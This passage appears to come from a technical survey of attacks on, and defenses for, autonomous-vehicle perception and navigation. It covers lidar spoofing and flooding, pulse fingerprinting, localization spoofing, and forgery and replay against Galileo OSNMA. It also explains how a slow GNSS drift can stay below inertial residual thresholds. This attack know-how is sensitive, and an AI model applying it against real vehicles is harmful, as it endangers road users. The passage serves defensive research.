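The sensors must also agree on where things are. If a camera's orientation is off by one degree, an object 30 meters away appears about half a meter to the side, roughly the width of a pedestrian. Readings taken 50 milliseconds apart may not match either, because a car going 50 kilometers an hour travels 70 centimeters in that time. A system that requires both sensors to detect an object could then discard a real pedestrian, while one that accepts a detection from either could count the same person twice.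 A strict consistency check would also treat a camera knocked out of alignment as an attack.

How often a vehicle brakes unnecessarily depends mostly on the voting rule. With the error rates from the earlier example and one independent check of a clear road per second, a single sensor would give 36 false reports an hour. Accepting a report from either of two sensors doubles this to 72, while requiring both to agree reduces it to about one every three hours. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree gives about one an hour. As with PercepGuard's alarms, clustered errors would make the real numbers lower, but the rules would probably rank in the same order.

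A car could brake hard when two sensors detect an obstacle and gently when only one does. This makes a fake obstacle in one sensor less dangerous, but it also helps an attacker who hides a real obstacle from one of them. From 50 kilometers an hour, a car stops in 48 meters if it brakes gently, at two meters per second squared, and in 12 meters if it brakes hard, at eight. If only the lidar detects a pedestrian 30 meters ahead, the car has to start braking harder before it has determined which sensor is right.

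## Lidar that authenticates its own pulses

Sensor fusion accepts lidar readings and then checks them for conflicts with other sensors. A lidar can also check incoming light and discard pulses that aren't its own before they become false points. Some commercial lidars already do this to a degree, although manufacturers added the feature to prevent interference between nearby lidars. A prototype chip from October 2026 makes the check stricter.

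### Time of flight

Most lidars send out a short laser pulse and measure the time $t$ until the echo returns. The light travels to the target and back, so the distance is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The echo from a pedestrian 40 meters away arrives after about 267 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond moves the resulting point by 15 centimeters.

A plain lidar receiver registers only when light arrives and how strong it is. A single pulse carries nothing that identifies the laser it came from, so the receiver treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo. An attacker who can predict when the lidar will fire can time false pulses to form the shape of a car. Even without that prediction, an attacker can flood the receiver with pulses. Because the lidar generally keeps one of the strongest peaks in each measurement, the flood replaces real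 echoes with points at random distances, and people and cars vanish from the data.

### Random timing and pulse pairs

Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of each pulse by a small amount. They measure from the actual moment of firing, so real distances stay correct. But a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker planned produces a point 15 meters out of place, so the points meant to form a fake car end up scattered. Random timing is less effective against flooding, which doesn't depend on when the lidar fires.

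Pulse fingerprinting also addresses flooding. The lidar sends two pulses per measurement, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. A flood can still get past this check by chance, because two of its many pulses will probably be the right time apart. If 50 pairs of attack pulses reach the receiver during one measurement and each has a 5% chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

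A longer code would make chance matches rarer, but eye safety limits how much laser power a lidar may emit. If the lidar splits that power among $N$ pulses, its range falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the original, so a four-pulse code would roughly halve the range.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured how well these features work on nine commercial lidars and used the measurements to simulate attacks on object detectors. Random timing cut the success rate of faking a car from 80–100% to 16–34% on average, for five detectors trained on the same dataset. It didn't help one of these detectors at all when it was trained on another dataset, nuScenes. That version reports a car even when only ten of the car's points are left, so scattered points are enough to fool it.

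Fingerprinting showed the opposite pattern. On the Hesai XT32, up to 113 false points got through, and in the simulations this many points created a false car almost as often as a complete set. But flooding removed very few real points. The table shows the share of points that flooding removed in the attacked area, and how often a simulated car then hit a stationary sedan. The car was driving at 40 kilometers an hour, and the attack began when it was 20 meters from the sedan.

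| Lidar | Protection | Points removed | Crashes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78.1% | 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 72.2% | 10 |
| Helios | Random timing | 24.8% | 10 |
| XT32 | Pulse pairs | 2.1% | 0 |

The Helios figure overstates the protection because this lidar has an unusually tall field of view. In the middle of the view, where cars and people appear, flooding removed about as many points as it did on the unprotected models.

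### An adaptive attack and moving vehicles

A follow-up by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented in 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, largely overcame the XT32's protection with a flooding attack designed specifically against fingerprints. Across an area wide enough to hide a pedestrian, the attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all the points of another fingerprinted lidar, the AT128. The older attack had removed at most about 20% from either.

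The team also attacked lidars on a car driving toward a pedestrian who stood beside the lane. At 60 kilometers an hour, the older attack hid the pedestrian from a lidar with random timing in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 meters away. That is roughly the car's braking distance, not counting reaction time.

The results for the fingerprinted AT128 are harder to interpret because its detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. Beyond 50 meters, it found the pedestrian every time without an attack and never during one, so the attack clearly worked. Between 20 and 30 meters, it missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases without an attack and 50% with one, so the test provides no evidence that the attack had any effect at that distance.

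In a closed-loop test, a small vehicle running Autoware drove into an inflatable car at 5 kilometers an hour because flooding had hidden the car from its lidar. The vehicle used the VLP-32c, which has neither protection, so the crash doesn't show how a fingerprinted lidar would perform. Sato and colleagues recommend stronger randomization, an alarm for the characteristic noise that flooding leaves in the data, and slowing down when the alarm sounds.

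### A fingerprint with two parts

The October 2026 chip adds brightness to the fingerprint. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a design that picks two random values for each shot $k$. One is the interval $\Delta t_k$ between the two pulses, and the other is the ratio $r_k$ of their amplitudes, or strengths. The receiver measures the interval $\Delta\hat{t}$ and ratio $\hat{r}$ of each pair of incoming pulses and accepts the pair only if

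$$|\Delta\hat{t}-\Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r}-r_k| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. Suppose the lidar sends pulses 300 nanoseconds apart with strengths in the ratio 5:3, or about 1.67. Two equally strong attack pulses 300 nanoseconds apart have the right interval but a ratio of 1, so the receiver rejects them.

The lidar can't know in advance how strong an echo will be, since a dark coat reflects much less light than a white wall. The ratio avoids this problem. If distance and surface reduce both pulses to a share $a$ of their original strengths $A_1$ and $A_2$, the received ratio is

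$$\hat{r}=\frac{aA_1}{aA_2}=\frac{A_1}{A_2}=r_k.$$

The share is nearly the same for both pulses because they follow the same path to the same target within a few hundred nanoseconds. In 300 nanoseconds, a car going 60 kilometers an hour moves only five thousandths of a millimeter. However, the measured ratio is correct only if the receiver responds in proportion to the light, and very strong light can saturate it.

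An attacker who varies pulse strength at random will sometimes match both the interval and the ratio. In the earlier example with 50 pairs, if one in ten pairs with the right interval also has the right ratio, the chance of at least one false match falls from 92% to 22%.

Measuring pulse strength normally requires digitizing the signal continuously, which uses a lot of power. The chip instead digitizes only three samples around each peak and fits a parabola through them to estimate the exact time of the peak. This cuts digitizing power by 99% and still resolves distances to one centimeter.

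### What the chip's test measured

Nonaka and colleagues flooded the prototype while it scanned a pedestrian 40 meters away. Every measurement failed without the new check, and the pedestrian disappeared from the scan, but 73% of the points remained when the check was on. When there was no attack, all measurements succeeded whether or not the check was on.

A detector would probably still recognize a pedestrian from 73% of the points. In moving-vehicle tests, Sato and colleagues found that an attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the person completely. But a distant pedestrian returns few points, so losing 27% of them could matter more.

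The team applied the check to recorded data after the test, rather than having the chip authenticate pulses as it ran. They had scanned the scene twice under attack, each time with a different laser strength, so the experiment didn't test pulse pairs whose ratio changes with every shot, the feature meant to stop an attacker from adapting. The test also took place indoors and covered only the older flooding attack, not the one designed against fingerprints.

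The method may still reduce the lidar's range, despite its perfect result without an attack. Both pulses must return strongly enough for the receiver to measure them, so the weaker one limits the range. The laser driver can lower a pulse to 10% of full strength. By the same square-root rule as for longer codes, that pulse would reach only about a third as far as a full-strength one, so a long-range lidar could use only some of the available ratios.

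### Genuine pulses on a false path

An attacker who catches the lidar's pulses and sends them back also copies their fingerprint. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their chip needs a separate defense against this. But the relayed light can only arrive late, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker's device, and it always appears in the direction of that device.

Mirrors can mislead a lidar that authenticates its pulses, because the reflected pulses really do come from the lidar and no fingerprint can expose the error. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors costing about $60 to hide objects and create false ones. When a pulse bounces off a mirror to another object and returns the same way, the lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line, which places the object behind the mirror. In tests with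 a vehicle running Autoware, these false points led to emergency braking. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal cameras and sensor fusion as possible defenses.

### Recovering echoes from the full waveform

Flooding hides real echoes but doesn't destroy them. The receiver records how the light's strength changes over time, called the full waveform, but the lidar normally discards this record after picking a peak. PULSAR-Net, a method introduced by Yoshida, Sato and colleagues in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (April 2026), uses the full waveform to recover the missing points.

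It relies on a feature of many modern lidars, which fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the receivers record the same attack pulses at the same moments. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different spot. A neural network compares the waveforms and labels each part as background, real echo or attack. The software then deletes the attack pulses and looks for the peak in what remains.

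In simulated attacks on street recordings, PULSAR-Net placed 86% of points within half a meter of their true position when five lasers fired together, and 68% when each fired alone. Without a defense, 3% of points were that accurate. Subtracting the average of the five waveforms instead raised this to only 38%, because it left traces of the attack and weakened the real echoes.

The team then attacked a real lidar built with a major supplier. A detector recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar stood still and 73% when it was moving at up to 30 kilometers an hour. This 73% counts vehicles, so it isn't comparable with the 73% of points that survived in the chip's test. PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on an RTX 5090 graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. However, a carmaker would need a lidar that outputs its waveforms, and few commercial models do. The real-world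 tests used only the older flooding attack.

### Frequency-modulated lidar

A frequency-modulated lidar sends out a continuous beam instead of pulses and steadily changes its frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing light has moved on to a different frequency. The receiver mixes the two, and their difference is

$$f = \frac{2dS}{c},$$

where $S$ is the rate at which the frequency changes. A larger difference means a more distant object. Light from an unrelated laser doesn't keep in step with the outgoing beam and mostly fails to produce a clear signal, so this kind of lidar resists ordinary spoofing without an added code. A mirror could still mislead it, because the light in that case is its own.

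Nonaka and colleagues say that complexity and cost have kept these lidars out of price-sensitive cars, but give no price. The survey of nine lidars included none of this type, so the claim of robustness is based on the physics, not on comparable attack tests.

### Checks on occlusion and shadows

Software can also look for false objects after the lidar has produced its points, which requires no new hardware. CARLO, which rejects a detected car if too many lidar points lie behind it, comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. For each car, it calculates

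$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the car's box}}{\text{all points in that direction}}.$$

If 1,000 beams point toward a real car and 50 pass through its windows, $g$ is 5%. If an attacker fakes a car with 100 points, the other 900 beams continue to whatever lies behind it, and $g$ is 90%. Only in unclear cases does CARLO also run a slower check, which estimates how much of the box the beams crossed without hitting anything. The average time per car is 8.5 milliseconds.

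CARLO reduced the average success rate of false cars to 5.5% and rejected very few real cars, all at least 40 meters away. An adaptive attack that tried to shrink the false car's box also failed. SVF, a second design by Sun and colleagues, trains the detector itself to use such clues. It lowered the success rate to 2.3%, but average precision for moderately difficult cars fell by two to three percentage points. A related method, Shadow-Catcher, examines the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object leaves behind it in the data.

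All three checks depend on the attacker being unable to fake a complete car. Sun and colleagues assumed a limit of 200 false points, the most their equipment could produce, but Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000. In the example above, an attacker who fakes 950 of the 1,000 points brings $g$ down to 5%, the same as for the real car. Of the nine lidars, only the old VLP-16 allowed such precise control, so the checks may still be useful on newer models. 3D-TC2, by You and colleagues, compares objects with earlier frames and doesn't depend on the number of points. But none of these checks can recover a pedestrian whose points the attacker has removed.

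### When the lidar misjudges the car's own position

Many self-driving vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves. The software aligns each new scan with a map or earlier scans to calculate how far the vehicle has moved. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, attacked this process on a real ground vehicle. The table gives the average position error in meters for three common programs.

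| Localization program | Real points removed | False wall added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 | 2.8 |

An error of 0.29 meters can be enough to put a car over the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 meters on a highway. But the vehicle in these tests relied on lidar alone, and the team had limited the lidar's range to 50 meters. In simulated places with landmarks on all sides, removing points shifted the estimated position by less than half a meter on average.

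Nagata and colleagues suggested combining lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't respond to laser light. Their next study, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), showed that this isn't always enough. It tested a stronger attack in which the false wall moves. In simulated drives through places with many landmarks, the attack caused errors of at least three meters in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for a stationary wall. In a real indoor test, it succeeded almost every time against three programs, two of which combined lidar with inertial data. When a program merges both sources into one estimate, false lidar points can still distort that estimate.

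ISD-SLAM, the defense in the same March 2026 paper, keeps the inertial estimate separate. It calculates the vehicle's movement by dead reckoning, which means adding up measured motion from the last known position. It then compares the result with the lidar's estimate:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}.$$

The two errors measure how much the estimates differ in direction and speed, and the weights $w$ set how much each error counts. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, the software restarts the lidar program and joins the new path to the old one, assuming the vehicle kept a constant velocity in between.

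In simulation, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of attacked cases, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The paper reports that the defense suppressed the sharp rise in position error, but it shows the remaining error only as a curve and gives no number, so it is unclear whether the car would have stayed in its lane. The results also can't be compared directly with the errors of over 4.2 meters on the real vehicle, because Nagata and colleagues tested the defense only in simulation and with a different localization program.

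Dead reckoning can't replace the lidar for long. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, a car moving at 10 meters a second drifts sideways by 17 centimeters every second and uses up the 0.29-meter margin in less than two seconds. Assuming constant velocity adds more error if the car brakes or turns during the attack.

The study also doesn't report a separate test without an attack, and the 96% figure can't replace one. If one in ten of the tested scans was under attack, the 96% figure corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 0.45%. At ten scans a second, that is roughly 160 false alarms an hour, although many would probably occur in clusters. Each false alarm would switch a healthy vehicle to dead reckoning and restart its localization, so the defense could add small position errors to ordinary driving.

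Most of this evidence comes from one research group. Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University co-authored both lidar attack studies, both localization papers, and the papers on the chip and PULSAR-Net. The group knows the attacks well, but it has mostly tested its defenses against its own attacks. An independent team might find weaknesses that it missed.

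## Signed satellite navigation messages and the inertial cross-check

Most outdoor vehicles can calculate their position from satellite signals. These signals are weak and their civilian formats are public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now authenticates the data in one of its civilian signals. This stops an attacker from inventing the data but not from delaying a genuine signal, so vehicles also compare the satellite position with their own measured motion.

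### Position from arrival times

Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message, which describes its orbit and clock, on top of a ranging code, a fast pattern that the receiver knows in advance. The receiver lines up its own copy of the code with the incoming one to find out when the signal arrived, and converts the travel time into a distance. For satellite $j$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_j = \lVert \mathbf{x}_r-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert + c\,b_r,$$

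where $\mathbf{x}_r$ is the receiver's position, $\mathbf{x}_j$ the satellite's position, $c$ the speed of light and $b_r$ the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

The receiver gets $\mathbf{x}_j$ from the navigation message and $\rho_j$ from the signal's arrival time. An attacker who delays a genuine signal by one microsecond increases $\rho_j$ by 300 meters, but the message is still authentic.

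The simplest such attack records all the signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them. Every signal then has the same extra delay, which the receiver treats as an error in its own clock. The receiver therefore calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna instead of its own. An attacker who delays each satellite's signal by a different amount can shift the calculated position elsewhere.

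### Tags first, keys later

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) protects the navigation message, but a satellite can send only 600 bits of OSNMA data every 30 seconds. A digital signature takes at least 512 bits, so signing every message separately would use almost all of that space. Authenticating messages with a secret key shared by all receivers would take less space, but anyone who extracted the key from one receiver could forge messages for the others.

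OSNMA instead uses a protocol named TESLA (unrelated to the carmaker). The satellite sends its navigation data, then a 40-bit tag calculated from the data with a secret key, and later publishes the key. The receiver stores the data and the tag until the key arrives, then calculates the tag itself and compares the result with the stored tag. A random guess at the tag would be right about once in a trillion tries.

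The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators start with a random last key and work backward with a function $F$ that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

$$K_i = F(K_{i+1}).$$

The satellites then publish the keys in the opposite order. For example, suppose a chain has three keys, and $F$ squares a number and keeps the last two digits. If the last key is 37, the one before it is 69, because $37^2 = 1369$. The first, or root, key is 61, because $69^2 = 4761$. Galileo signs only the root key, and the receiver verifies that signature with Galileo's public key.

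When key 69 arrives, the receiver squares it, keeps the last two digits, 61, and accepts the key. An invented key such as 50 gives 00 and fails. Anyone could reverse this toy function by trying all hundred two-digit numbers, but real keys are far too long for that. The table shows when the receiver can check two sets of navigation data, A and B.

| Time | Satellite sends | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
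| 0–30 s | Data A | Stores A |
| 30–60 s | Data B, and a tag for A made with key 69 | Stores both |
| 60–90 s | Key 69, and a tag for B made with key 37 | Checks 69 against 61, then checks A |
| 90–120 s | Key 37 | Checks 37 against 69, then checks B |

If a bridge blocks the signal between 60 and 90 seconds, the receiver misses key 69, but it can still calculate that key from the later key, 37, and use it to check message A. Some Galileo satellites send no OSNMA data, so other satellites broadcast tags that authenticate their messages.

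Once key 69 is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for false data. The receiver can therefore trust a tag only if it arrived before its key became public. To check this, the receiver needs its own clock.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set the synchronization limit at 30 seconds. A receiver may use OSNMA only if its own clock and the time in the signal differ by less than half that limit, or 15 seconds. For receivers with less accurate clocks, Galileo also sends authentication tags whose keys follow five minutes later than usual, which raises the permitted difference to 165 seconds.

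### Who uses OSNMA, and how long it takes

Public testing of Galileo's OSNMA began in November 2021, according to the EU space agency's announcement *From Testing to Operations* (2025). The service became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a smart tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times and places so that inspectors can check whether drivers rest enough. The rule doesn't require the vehicle to steer by authenticated positions.

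OSNMA on its own isn't meant for steering either, because the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits it to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. The document also gives the time within which a receiver can calculate its first position from authenticated data in 95% of cases.

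| What the receiver has already stored | Ordinary tags | Tags with late keys |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and a verified chain key | 130 s | 460 s |
| Public key only | 300 s | 520 s |
| Neither | Up to 6 hours | Up to 6 hours |

*Improving Galileo OSNMA Time to First Authenticated Fix* reports that an ordinary first position from Galileo typically takes 30 to 60 seconds. A delivery robot that waited for an authenticated position would often stand still for an extra minute or more at each startup. A receiver that lacks the public key may wait up to six hours for it, because the satellites broadcast it only every six hours, but a connected vehicle can download it.

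The delay matters less once the receiver is running, because it can combine authenticated orbit data with new arrival times until the data expire, without waiting for a new key before each position. The European Union aims to provide fresh tags for at least four satellites within every 30 seconds, at least 95% of the time. The remaining 5% could total 72 minutes a day, though a vehicle may still be able to calculate its position during that time using older authenticated data. The 95% target doesn't account for buildings, trees or interference, which can block the tags as well as the signal itself.

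OSNMA can also reject genuine data. In rare cases, a status flag differs between two of Galileo's frequencies, and the next tag for that satellite may then fail. A receiver with only four satellites in view would have no replacement for the one it lost.

### When the reference clock is wrong

The clock check only tests whether the receiver's clock agrees with the time in the signal. If both are two days slow, the check passes. The keys from two days ago are already public, so an attacker can use them to attach valid tags to false data.

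Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested this on two commercial and two software receivers. Their study first appeared in January 2025, and a later revision added new experiments. With the reference clocks falsified, all four receivers accepted false signals as authenticated:

- A Septentrio receiver accepted a recording about 150 seconds old. It measured a difference of only 0.061 seconds between its clock and the signal.
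- A u-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old. It also accepted forged signals for four distant places and calculated positions close to the intended ones.
- Two open-source programs, GNSS-SDR and OSNMAlib, accepted signals forged on two frequencies at once.

The evidence is strongest for the u-blox receiver. For the Septentrio, the paper reports only a test with the replayed recording. That recording apparently came from the same laboratory, so replaying it mainly falsified the time. The two programs are not independent confirmations, because one calculated positions while the other checked tags. With the team's equipment, forgery worked reliably only within four meters, though a stronger transmitter could reach farther.

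The attacker still couldn't forge a signature or calculate an unpublished key, so the forged signals had to carry a time in the past. A receiver that stores the last trusted time and rejects any earlier time would block much of this attack. Wang and colleagues recommend such a rule. They also recommend turning OSNMA off when the time source is untrusted, using authenticated network time, and restricting access to the functions that set a receiver's clock.

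Even with authenticated network time, an attacker can delay a genuine time message on its way to or from the server, as *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) points out. The receiver can limit the resulting error by timing the exchange. If a reply arrives 0.2 seconds after the request, the attacker can have added at most 0.2 seconds of delay.

A vehicle without a connection has to rely on its own clock. If the clock may be off by at most $B$ seconds and gains or loses $e$ seconds a day, it can run without correction for about

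$$N = \frac{B}{e}\ \text{days}.$$

An ordinary crystal with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day and reaches the 15-second limit in about nine days. A temperature-compensated crystal with an error of one part per million would take almost six months. Better clocks cost more, but they allow a stricter limit or let a parked vehicle stay offline for longer.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that Galileo use different keys for different regions. All satellites currently publish the same key at the same time, so an attacker can use one published key to forge signals for any place on Earth. With regional keys, an attacker could forge positions only within the region whose keys they had collected.

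### Genuine signals that arrive late

An attacker who replays signals quickly enough doesn't need a false clock. A signal delayed by a few seconds still contains genuine data and valid tags, and the delay is within the clock check's limit. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study demonstrated such a real-time replay against a receiver with OSNMA.

OSNMA makes replay somewhat harder. Nobody can predict the bits of a tag before the satellite sends them, so an attacker who needs to transmit one of those bits before receiving it has to guess. This helps only if the receiver looks for the errors that wrong guesses cause, and an attacker who only delays signals doesn't need to guess.

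Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) addresses the ranging code itself. It encrypts one of the codes on Galileo's E6 frequency, so an attacker can't generate it in advance. Giving every receiver the secret key would bring back the problem of extraction, so SAS uses the OSNMA keys instead. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026), in *Beyond OSNMA*, describes the steps for the European Commission:

1. Before the journey, the receiver downloads short pieces of the future code, each locked with an OSNMA key that Galileo hasn't published yet.
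2. At the scheduled moment, it records a few tens of milliseconds of the E6 signal.
3. When the satellites publish the OSNMA key, the receiver unlocks the matching piece of code.
4. It searches for that piece in the recording. A match at the expected time confirms the distance measurement.

This confirmation always comes late. The downloaded pieces cover at most 16 of every 200 milliseconds, and in an example from the Commission's slides, the checks are 30 seconds apart. A car at 50 kilometers an hour travels more than 400 meters between checks, and it also has to wait for the key. SAS can therefore expose a false position but can't prevent the car from acting on it first. The car also needs a receiver for the E6 frequency and an internet connection to download the pieces.

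SAS does not rule out replay altogether, either. A recording of the whole signal includes the encrypted code, so a rebroadcast copy still matches but arrives late. If all the satellites' signals are late by the same microsecond, the receiver can detect the delay only with a clock accurate to about a microsecond, far better than OSNMA requires. Fernandez-Hernandez also states that a match proves that the measurement is authentic only under some assumptions.

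SAS was still in testing in autumn 2026. Galileo began encrypting the code on two satellites on 3 December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the encrypted code over Europe for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls this the first civilian position with both authenticated data and authenticated ranging. The Commission plans to declare an initial service in early 2027.

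The United States has no comparable civilian service for GPS yet. Its main candidate design is Chimera, short for Chips Message Robust Authentication. Chimera changes the open ranging code at secret positions and leaves most of it intact. The receiver stores the incoming signal, obtains the key shortly afterward and checks whether the changes are where they should be.

*Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes two ways to deliver the key: a slow channel that sends it through the satellites in minutes, and a fast channel that sends it over the internet in seconds. On NTS-3, an experimental US satellite launched in August 2025, each fast key applies to either 1.5 or 6 seconds of signal. The fast channel would considerably shorten the time a vehicle acts on an unchecked position, but only while the vehicle has an internet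 connection.

So far, an adaptation of Chimera has only been proposed for GPS. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, April 2026) describes the US Department of Transportation's task as developing requirements and a strategy for GPS authentication. The department plans one service that authenticates both data and ranging and depends on the satellites, and another that authenticates only the open navigation data through a separate channel.

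Receivers with several antennas could help sooner. They can distinguish genuine signals, which arrive from all over the sky, from a single transmitter's fake ones, which all arrive from one direction. Hansen and Skalski note that the US has removed one type of adaptive antenna from its list of controlled military equipment, which makes it easier to sell for civilian use.

### Comparing the position with measured motion

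Inertial sensors don't receive radio signals, so a spoofer can't change their readings by transmitting false satellite signals. The vehicle's software uses them to predict where the vehicle should be when the next satellite position arrives. Along one direction, with a last position $p$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and time step $\Delta t$, the prediction $\hat p$ and its difference from the satellite position $z$ are

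$$\hat p = p + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2, \qquad r = z - \hat p.$$

The software rejects the satellite position if the difference $r$, called the residual, exceeds a threshold based on the usual errors. Suppose the typical error is 0.3 meters for the prediction and 0.4 meters for the satellite position. Their combined error is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2} = 0.5$ meters, and a threshold of three times that is 1.5 meters. A sudden jump of ten meters would exceed this threshold immediately.

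With normally distributed errors, this threshold wrongly rejects 0.27% of genuine positions, or about ten an hour at one check per second. Raising it to 2.5 meters would cut this to about one every 20 days, but larger spoofed shifts in position would also pass. Streets with tall buildings cause more rejections because signals bounce off walls and arrive late even without an attacker.

After the software rejects satellite data, the vehicle has to rely on dead reckoning with its inertial sensors. It can do so only briefly, because an acceleration error of just 0.01 meters per second squared shifts the estimated position by half a meter after ten seconds and by 18 meters after a minute.

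This dependence is what a patient attacker exploits. After accepting a satellite position, the software moves its own estimate some of the way toward it, and the next prediction starts from there. If it corrects a share $K$ of each residual and the attacker moves the false position by $d$ meters per update, the residual settles at

$$r = \frac{d}{K}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ meters and $K = 0.2$, the residual never exceeds 0.5 meters, a third of the threshold. After one minute at one update per second, the false position is off by 6 meters and the estimate is off by 5.6 meters. Software that also corrects its speed estimate follows a steady drift more closely, which makes the residual even smaller.

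Averaging the residuals over time can reveal such a drift because it cancels out most of the random error but not the drift. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 residuals has a typical error of 0.1 meters, so a constant 0.5 meters is obvious. But the attacker can slow the drift to two centimeters per second, which reduces the residual to 0.1 meters. Averaging would then need 225 checks, or nearly four minutes, to detect it at the same three-to-one threshold. The error in the estimate passes the 0.29-meter lane margin for local roads after about 19 seconds, and it exceeds four meters by the time averaging detects the drift.

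### FusionRipper and the lane check

Self-driving cars often combine satellite positions and inertial data with lidar, which should make a slow drift in a spoofed position harder to hide. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drift with Devil*, using localization software of the kind found in Baidu's Apollo. Their attack, FusionRipper, exploits moments when the software rates its other inputs as less reliable and so gives the satellite position more weight. The false position can then dominate the estimate so strongly that the software treats correct lidar readings as errors.

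In simulated spoofing on recordings of six real drives, FusionRipper shifted the estimated position far enough to send the car off the road at least 97% of the time, and far enough to send it onto the wrong side of the road at least 91.3% of the time. When the attacker had to choose the settings in advance, the average success rates were still above 80%. Because the spoofing was simulated, these figures don't include the difficulty of taking over a moving car's receiver. They do show that adding sensors isn't enough to protect the car if one sensor can dominate the shared estimate.

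*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), by Shen, Luo and colleagues, proposes a defense called LD³ that uses the car's camera. LD³ measures how far the car is from the lane markings and compares this with its estimated position on the map. The comparison reveals slow drifts that inertial sensors miss, because the camera measures this distance afresh in each image. If the two differ too much, the car stops using the suspect position and follows the markings to a stop within its lane.

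On recorded drives, LD³ detected every FusionRipper attack and raised no false alarms. Against adaptive attackers who kept the drift small enough to avoid detection, it kept the deviation below what the attacks needed to succeed. But it depends on visible lane markings, which can wear away or be covered by snow. It also checks only sideways errors, so it would miss a false position ahead of or behind the car in the same lane, which could make the car expect a junction too early or too late.

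Newer designs keep several independent checks instead of relying on one combined estimate. ISD-SLAM, the 2026 lidar defense, keeps its inertial estimate separate. The Commission's prototype SAS receiver combines signal authentication with OSNMA, tests for unusual signal power and inconsistent measurements, and searches for the genuine signal behind a false one. It also has an inertial sensor and can obtain authenticated network time.

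Each added check also makes the vehicle more likely to reject a genuine position. If each of five independent checks wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine positions and any one of them can block a position, the vehicle loses about 0.5% of genuine positions, or 18 an hour at one position per second. Single losses are harmless because the inertial sensors can cover a second or two. But reflections from a tall building may trigger several rejections in a row, and the vehicle then has to slow down or find its position some other way.

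## Training on simulated patches and random variation

The scene in front of a camera can't be authenticated with a signature the way a satellite's messages can. If a patch gets past the checks described so far, the vision model has to work correctly despite it. Engineers can prepare the model for this by changing its training data. This adds no computing time once the machine is in use, whereas RECLAIM, for example, needs almost six seconds for each full search.

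Domain randomization randomly varies properties of the training scenes, such as textures, lighting and viewpoint. Developers mostly use it to help robots trained in simulation cope with the real world. A related method, random occlusion, covers parts of the image with gray squares or noise so that the model learns to work with an incomplete view. In adversarial training, a program instead optimizes patches during training to cause errors in the model, and the model trains on images containing them. The program can also simulate how a printed patch would look from different angles, in different light and with a printer's color errors.

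### Why a good average doesn't rule out a bad worst case

Domain randomization looks for model weights $\theta$ that keep the average error low:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y)\big].$$

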